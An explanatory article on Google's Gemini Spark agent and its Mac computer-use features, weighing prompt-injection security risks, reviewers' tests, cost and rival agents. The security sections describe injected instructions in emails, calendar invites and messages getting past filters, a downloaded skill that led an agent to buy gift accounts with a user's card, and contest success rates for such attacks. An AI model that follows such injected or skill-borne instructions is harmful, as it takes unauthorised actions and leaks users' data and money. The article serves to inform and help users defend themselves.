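Google also trains or programs Gemini to refuse certain harmful requests, including some that break Google's rules on the use of AI. This mainly guards against users who want to misuse the agent, but it may also stop Gemini from following an injected instruction to do something obviously harmful.

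Many damaging actions, however, look like things people do every day, such as forwarding documents, sharing folders and changing payment details. Whether forwarding a contract is harmful depends on who receives it and whether the user wanted it sent, and the agent may not have that information. Asking the user to confirm is a better safeguard in such cases because the user knows what they intended and who should receive the contract.

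### Extra risks when Gemini operates Mac apps

Computer use lets prompt injection start and do damage in more places. A malicious instruction in one app could lead Gemini to act in any other app it is allowed to use, according to Cross, who reports several warnings from Google's documentation. Google says code editors and developer tools are riskier than other apps because Gemini might run commands or change files through them.

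Gemini can also read login codes that appear on the screen. Many websites text the user a code after they enter a password, so that a thief who has only the password can't get in. If the user's text messages also appear on the Mac and Gemini can open them, it may see the code. Users can reduce this risk by blocking Gemini from messaging apps or by getting codes from an app on their phone.

Google lets users watch a live preview of Gemini's work and pause or stop it. Cross reports that Apple's second beta of macOS 27.3, released on 16 November, alerts users when one app is controlling another. The alert could reveal unexpected activity, but only if someone is looking at the Mac.

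Google's developer guide warns that computer use is a preview and "may contain errors and security vulnerabilities". *Gemini can now control Mac apps, but you still shouldn't let it* (2026), from the Apple news site AppleInsider, goes further and argues that the security risks outweigh the convenience. That advice is sensible for a Mac full of confidential client files, but it seems too strict for someone who lets Gemini use one photo editor on copies of holiday pictures.

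### Skills written by strangers

A skill can be dangerous because the agent is supposed to follow its instructions. An attacker who persuades someone to install a malicious skill doesn't need to hide instructions in a document.

Search Engine Journal retells a case involving Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A cybersecurity expert in California found unwanted charges on his credit card and traced them to a skill he appears to have downloaded, which contained instructions to buy gift accounts with his stored payment details. The report is second-hand and concerns another company's agent, but Gemini's skills are also reusable instructions.

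Users should read a skill before adding it and write their own when they can. There is no reason for a skill that formats invoices to mention payments, passwords or unfamiliar websites. If a skill is too long or technical to understand, it is safer not to use it.

### How often attacks succeed

The best recent figures come from a public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026). In the contest, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack agents based on 13 leading AI models. They placed malicious instructions in material such as emails, documents and code, and tried to manipulate the agent without the user noticing. The 41 scenarios covered agents that used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer.

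The attackers succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Every model was vulnerable, but some were much more so than others:

| Model | Successful attacks | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (lowest rate) | 0.5% | 1 in 200 |
| All 13 models together | 3.2% | 1 in 31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (highest rate) | 8.5% | 1 in 12 |

Google had said in June 2025 that training on attacks "significantly enhanced" the defences of its Gemini 2.5 models. That may be true, since the models could have improved and still been easier to fool than their rivals. But the training was not enough to protect Gemini 2.5 Pro from hundreds of people inventing new attacks.

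These percentages are the chance that an attempted attack works, not the chance that a task goes wrong. Suppose an agent reads 200 emails a day, or 73,000 a year, and one in 10,000 contains a competent attack. It would encounter about seven attacks a year. At a success rate of 8.5%, one would work about every 19 months, compared with about every 27 years at 0.5%. The number of attacks is invented, and email filters would catch some of them, but the example shows why a small difference in percentages can matter to someone who uses an agent every day.

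None of these results comes from tests of Spark, which initially ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model newer than the contest. Spark's newer models may resist attacks better, and the Gemini app's safeguards, such as filters and confirmation requests, could stop an attack that the model fails to resist.

He and Zharmagambetov found only a weak link between a model's ability and its resistance to attack, so a more intelligent model isn't necessarily safer. An attack that works on one model may fail on another. The organisers published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, a Chinese model, but on none of the closed models, whose developers keep the underlying files private.

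### Flaws researchers have found in Gemini

Researchers have also found prompt injection flaws in Gemini products that people were already using:

- **Three flaws found by Tenable.** Infosecurity Magazine's *Gemini Trifecta Highlights Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection* reports that Google fixed all three. Tenable, a security company, advised organisations to assume that text from attackers will reach their AI systems.
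- **Calendar invitations.** According to TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites*, an attacker could use an invitation to steal details of private meetings, with little action by the victim. The report says the flaw has since been mitigated.
- **Text messages.** Kaspersky's *Attacks on Gemini* describes two studies, one using calendar invitations and the other messages from any messaging app. In both, researchers got past several layers of filters by combining techniques, and Gemini did things the user had not authorised.

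In *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in June that notifications on Android phones could carry such attacks. The article may refer to the same research on messages.

These cases matter to Spark's users because it can also read calendars and emails. The repeated use of calendar invitations suggests that fixing one flaw doesn't necessarily prevent the next. Declining an unexpected invitation may not help if the agent has already read it.

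Researchers do not appear to have published a security flaw in Spark or Tasks itself by early December 2026. Adversa AI mentions a calendar attack on "this product" in its combined rating of Gemini Agent and Spark, but it is probably referring to the earlier research on Gemini.

### Willison's warning and Google's answer

The day after Google announced Spark, Willison looked for an explanation of how it would handle prompt injection. The best he found was a passage for business customers. He hoped Google had made Spark "bullet-proof", given how much sensitive data people would entrust to it. He feared that otherwise it might become the "challenger disaster" that agent security had not yet had.

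He was presumably referring to the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. NASA had known about the faulty seals that caused the accident, but earlier shuttles had flown safely with them. In the same way, people may grow careless about a risky agent because nothing has gone wrong yet.

Besides the temporary virtual machines, the passage he quoted described encrypted passwords that the agent could not see directly and a gateway that checks all the agent's traffic and enforces rules against data leaks. The gateway is the most relevant to his concern because it might stop private data from leaving even after an attacker had fooled the model. But Google wrote the passage for companies, and its consumer help page does not list such a gateway among the safeguards.

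It is unclear whether Google replied to Willison directly, but its help page partly answers him. The page explains prompt injection, lists the consumer safeguards and states that they "do not guarantee protection against all risks". It is more informative and more candid than the May passage.

### Supervising an agent that works unattended

Google tells users that "your active supervision is the most important way to protect against risk". It asks them to supervise the agent especially closely when it uses connected apps such as Google Workspace, or does anything where a mistake could cause problems. These warnings apply to most of the tasks Google recommends, including tidying an inbox and preparing a budget.

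Google also markets Spark as an agent that can work unattended. In its post about the Mac release, Google suggested giving Spark a job from a phone to "let it execute the work on your computer while you're away". On its page for the Mac app, Google says Spark "operates autonomously, but always under your direction". But a user who gives clear directions at 9 am and then leaves Spark unsupervised might not see a mistake until the evening.

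Requests for confirmation partly resolve this conflict, because they involve the user before certain important actions. They don't show everything the agent reads or every decision it makes in between, and checking all of that would remove much of the benefit. Reviewing each run of an hourly schedule for two minutes would take 48 minutes a day.

A more realistic approach is to decide which tasks need watching by looking at what they involve:

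| Task | Reads strangers' text | Needs private data | Needs to send or change things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a daily news digest | Yes | No | No |
| Sort receipts the user scanned | No | Yes | Yes |
| Summarise an inbox | Yes | Yes | No |
| Answer emails | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The news digest and the receipts are the tasks best suited to running unattended, because a mistake in the digest does little harm and an attacker has no obvious way to put text in the user's own scans. Answering emails needs the most supervision.

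The table shows what each task needs, which may be less than what the agent can use. If Gmail is connected, a malicious web page could still instruct the agent to open Gmail while it prepares the news digest. Writing "don't use Gmail" in the request may help, but the model may not follow that instruction. Disconnecting Google Workspace from Gemini is more reliable, although the user would then have to reconnect it for any task that needs Gmail, Calendar or Drive.

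## How well it works and how it compares with rivals

Reviewers found Spark good at jobs that draw on Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and less reliable when it had to fill gaps in a request. They tested it on the web, on phones or in Chrome, so their results are weak evidence of how well it sorts files or operates programs on a Mac. Rivals offered both abilities on the Mac before Google did.

### Jobs in Google's own services

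The most detailed test took place in late May, before Spark reached the Mac app. In a review for The Verge, *Gemini’s new AI agent is about as good as Google’s demo*, Peters (2026) gave Spark variations on the tasks Google had shown on stage at I/O.

The first was to draft an email to Peters's wife with the couple's average monthly grocery spending in 2026. Peters didn't give her name or say where the figures were, and the budget spreadsheet's file name didn't contain the word "budget". Spark found her address and the right spreadsheet, worked out the average and put a draft in Gmail. The draft used her first name, which isn't in her email address, and a sign-off that the couple use only with each other.

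The one flaw was that Spark included May, which had not ended, so the average was probably too low. A hypothetical household that spent $800 a month from January to April and $500 so far in May would get an average of $740. A reader of the email would be unlikely to guess that the real figure was about $800. Asking for "complete months only" would have avoided this.

The other requests had mixed results:

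| Request | What worked | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plan a block party | Spark drafted an email | The email mentioned a sign-up sheet that did not exist, and the slides were ugly |
| Add a hot pink reminder each month before a birthday | The reminders were on the right days | The colour was "flamingo", which Peters accepted as close enough |
| Email the family the first episode of a TV series | Spark named the right episode | It linked to a trailer and left out Peters's wife |
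| Write a checklist for starting preschool | Spark created the document | It could not share the document with Peters's wife |

Spark worked best when the information it needed was already in the account. Nobody had yet decided who would bring what to the block party, but Spark still produced a table of friends and family, which it labelled a "highly realistic reference". When Peters asked for the missing sign-up sheet, Spark created it and added the link to the draft in a few minutes.

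Another reviewer had similar success in August. In Android Authority's *Gemini Spark is almost a dream AI assistant* (2026), the reviewer asked Spark to help complain to Amazon about a defective mattress. Given only the product's name, Spark found the order in Gmail, found a customer support email address and drafted the complaint, which the reviewer only had to read and send. This test apparently used the Gemini website with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

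TechCrunch also found Spark useful in a test published on 30 May, but complained that it didn't connect to Google Keep, where many people store notes and lists. Google added that connection a month later.

### How much time it saves

Peters gave Spark the last three jobs in the table in a single request. It finished them about four minutes after he refused it access to his contacts. Android Authority's reviewer estimated that the mattress complaint would have taken at least 15 minutes by hand.

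Neither figure fully measures the time saved, because neither includes the time spent checking Spark's work. Peters kept watching Spark or reading its notifications, and asked what use an assistant is if you have to "micromanage their every move". Android Authority's reviewer found defects in some of Spark's results, and had to compare them with another Google app and then go back and forth with Spark to fix them.

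Whether the time saved justifies a subscription depends on how often someone has such jobs. If Spark saves 15 minutes on each job, the user spends 5 minutes checking the result, and an hour of their time is worth $30, the net saving is $5 per job. The user would need 20 jobs a month to cover the cheaper Ultra plan, at about $100, or four to cover Pro, at $20. Ultra includes other features, so a subscriber may not need Spark to cover the whole price.

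Peters tested Spark when it required Ultra, and did not think it was enough reason on its own to buy that plan. By August, Pro subscribers could use it too, and Android Authority's reviewer considered it increasingly good value. The two opinions differ less than they seem to, because the price of access had fallen by four-fifths. For free users, the agent is worth using if it saves more time than it takes to supervise.

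### The Mac features have had little testing

Spark got more reviews when it expanded to other desktop software, but they didn't cover its work on local files. TechRadar's *I tried Gemini Spark in Chrome and it's the perfect AI* was enthusiastic about using it for boring online jobs. That version runs in Chrome on both Windows and macOS, and browsing is a different task from sorting a Downloads folder.

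Tom's Guide's *I tried out Gemini on Mac* reviews the chatbot in the Mac app before Google added Spark. The reviewer found the app more useful than expected and liked not having to open a web browser first. That convenience is a good reason to install the app, but it doesn't show whether the agent can be trusted with invoices.

Coverage of the June release mostly repeated Google's examples or suggested similar ones. Android Authority, for instance, asked readers to imagine having Spark rename their photos after a holiday. AppleInsider's November article about computer use made an argument about security and did not test how accurately Gemini clicked.

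Google claims that Spark can turn "hours of manual file sorting into an instant action". If a person takes ten seconds to file a PDF, sorting 200 takes about 33 minutes, and two hours of sorting would mean about 720 PDFs. Some people have folders that large, but they would also have more files to check afterwards. "Instant" is also optimistic, because Spark took minutes to do small jobs in Peters's test.

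A useful test would report how many files the agent misplaced, how long it took, and how long the person spent checking and correcting the result. Google does not appear to have published these figures for the Mac, a success rate for the tasks users set, or the number of people who connect a folder. Free access in more than 180 markets indicates how many people could try the agent, but not how many found it worth using again.

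A few successful demonstrations would not show how reliable Spark is either. An agent that fails one task in five will complete ten in a row about 11% of the time, because 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11. If ten reviewers each tried ten tasks with such an agent, at least one would probably see no failures.

The existing reviews also cover older models. In August, Android Authority's reviewer complained mainly that Google's Flash models were less reliable at interpreting requests than Claude and ChatGPT. Google has since given free users Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which may have fixed some of the errors in these tests or introduced others.

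### How Spark compared with Perplexity Computer

Android Authority's article also contains the most direct comparison with a rival, Perplexity Computer. This is an agent for long, multi-step tasks from Perplexity, an AI company best known for its search engine. The reviewer had used both products extensively and preferred Perplexity Computer for serious work.

One reason was that Perplexity Computer, though it also made mistakes, was much better at checking its work before presenting the result, according to the reviewer. This spares the user from having to look for the errors it catches.

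Perplexity Computer also offers a wider choice of models. It can give each part of a task to a different company's model, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The reviewer's images, for example, came from ChatGPT. Spark uses only Google's models, so when a rival's model is better at something, Spark users have to wait for Google to improve its own.

Perplexity connected to far more professional software than Spark, such as Salesforce, HubSpot and Microsoft 365. Google's Workspace subscriptions for businesses did not include Spark at the time, which limited its use in offices that rely on Gmail and Docs.

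One experienced user who compared Spark with Perplexity Computer found Spark easier for a beginner. Spark cost $20 a month and Perplexity Computer $200, but the reviewer still thought Perplexity Computer was worth its price. The reviewer did not report giving both agents the same tasks and counting the errors. The comparison covers Perplexity's online agent, not Personal Computer, the related product that works with files and programs on a Mac.

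### Agents that work on a Mac

Four other agents are the closest alternatives to Gemini for work on a Mac:

- **Claude**, from Anthropic, has a mode called Cowork in its desktop app for work on documents and other files.
- **Codex**, from OpenAI, began as a tool for programmers but can also do other work on a computer.
- **Personal Computer**, from Perplexity, connects the company's online agent to a Mac, which can be a Mac mini that stays on all day.
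- **OpenClaw** is an open-source agent, meaning that anyone can read and change its code. People install it on their own computers and give it instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp.

The table shows the month each ability became available. The other details about rivals describe their versions from the first half of 2026, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Perplexity may have changed features and prices since then.

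| Agent | Local files | Control of Mac apps | Where the work runs | Starting work from a phone | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | June 2026 | November 2026 | Google's computers, plus the Mac for local files and apps | July 2026 | Free in many countries, but Google has plainly promised local files only on Ultra |
| Claude | January 2026 | March 2026 | The Mac, with the model on remote servers | March 2026 | From $20 a month |
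| Codex | February 2026, in its Mac app | April 2026 | The Mac or OpenAI's computers | At first only for work on OpenAI's computers | From $20 a month |
| Personal Computer | Announced March 2026 | Announced March 2026 | The Mac and Perplexity's computers | Part of the March announcement | $200 a month at launch |
| OpenClaw | November 2025, under an earlier name | Mainly through typed commands, the browser and add-ons | The user's own computer, usually with a model on remote servers | From the start, through messaging apps | Free software, but most users pay for a model |

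Where an assistant does its work is a poor guide to privacy. Claude can process a folder on the Mac, but its model runs in a data centre, so the text it reads leaves the computer. OpenClaw is the main exception, because a user can pair it with a model that runs on the same Mac. Models small enough for that are usually less capable than the ones Google or Anthropic provide.

Where the agent runs matters more for availability. Claude and Gemini can both work on local files only while the Mac is awake. Gemini's online tasks can continue after the laptop is closed, but an agent that runs entirely on the laptop stops. OpenClaw users get round this by running it on a computer that is always on.

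### What Google added later

By these dates, Gemini was more than five months behind Claude in working with local files, about four months behind in handling tasks started from a phone, and about eight months behind in controlling Mac apps.

When Google released its Mac app in April, Holguin noted in *Google launches new desktop Gemini app for Mac with screen sharing* that it lacked anything like Claude's computer use. A month later, 9to5Google described the file features Google was preparing as "table stakes" after Claude Cowork, meaning that any serious competitor now needed them. In *Google Brings Gemini Spark AI Agent to Mac*, published on the business technology site UC Today, Carey (2026) named Microsoft Copilot as another established rival and wrote that Gemini had spent much of the past year catching up.

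Users who wait longer for a feature may also get a less refined version, because a rival that released its own eight months earlier has had eight more months of complaints to learn from. This may explain why Android Authority's reviewer found Perplexity Computer more mature than Spark, though a company that releases later can also avoid its rivals' mistakes.

Google widened access to Spark faster, offering a free version in most of the world outside Europe within seven months of announcing the agent for its most expensive consumer plan. OpenClaw was free earlier, but its users have to install it, connect a model and secure it themselves, which rules it out for many people who might use Gemini for tasks such as finding a flight.

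### When Gemini is the better choice

The case for Gemini is strongest for people who already rely on Gmail, Calendar and Drive, because Google advertises these connections as needing "zero setup". This was useful for Peters's grocery email, which required a contact, a spreadsheet and a draft. Spark moved between them without being told where to look.

Other agents can also connect to Google's services. Android Authority's reviewer said this often takes complicated setup, but a user has to do it only once. After that, Gemini's advantage is smaller and depends on whether it finds the right information more often than other agents do, which no published test has measured.

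These results also depend on how much Google knows about the user. Peters had used a Google account for about 20 years and found that Spark worked best with Personal Intelligence turned on. Someone who has a new account or keeps that feature off for privacy should expect less impressive results.

On a Mac, Spark is best suited to jobs that start with local files and end in a Google service, such as the budget spreadsheet in Google's example. Ultra subscribers can try this at no extra cost. Buying Ultra just for Spark would be harder to recommend, because Claude offered work on local files for a fifth of the price.

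### When another agent makes more sense

Mac owners in most of Europe still can't get Tasks, so those who want an agent now have to use a rival such as Claude or OpenClaw, both of which are available there.

People who work in Microsoft 365 or Salesforce gain little from Gemini's Gmail integration, and Perplexity is likely to help them more because it connects to more services. Perplexity and OpenClaw are also better for people who want to choose the model. OpenClaw lets users inspect its code, although few have the skill to do this properly.

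Claude is the most obvious alternative to try first for simple work on local files. It costs less than Ultra. It has also offered the feature for longer, so there is reason to expect fewer problems, though that doesn't prove it sorts files more accurately.

A person with access to two agents can compare them on the same job. The designer from the earlier examples could make two copies of her folder of 200 PDFs, give both agents the same instructions, and record each one's errors and how long she spent checking its work. If Gemini misplaced four files and Claude two, the difference could easily be chance. She would learn more from which kinds of files each agent misplaced, since a misfiled invoice is more likely to cost her money than a misfiled manual.
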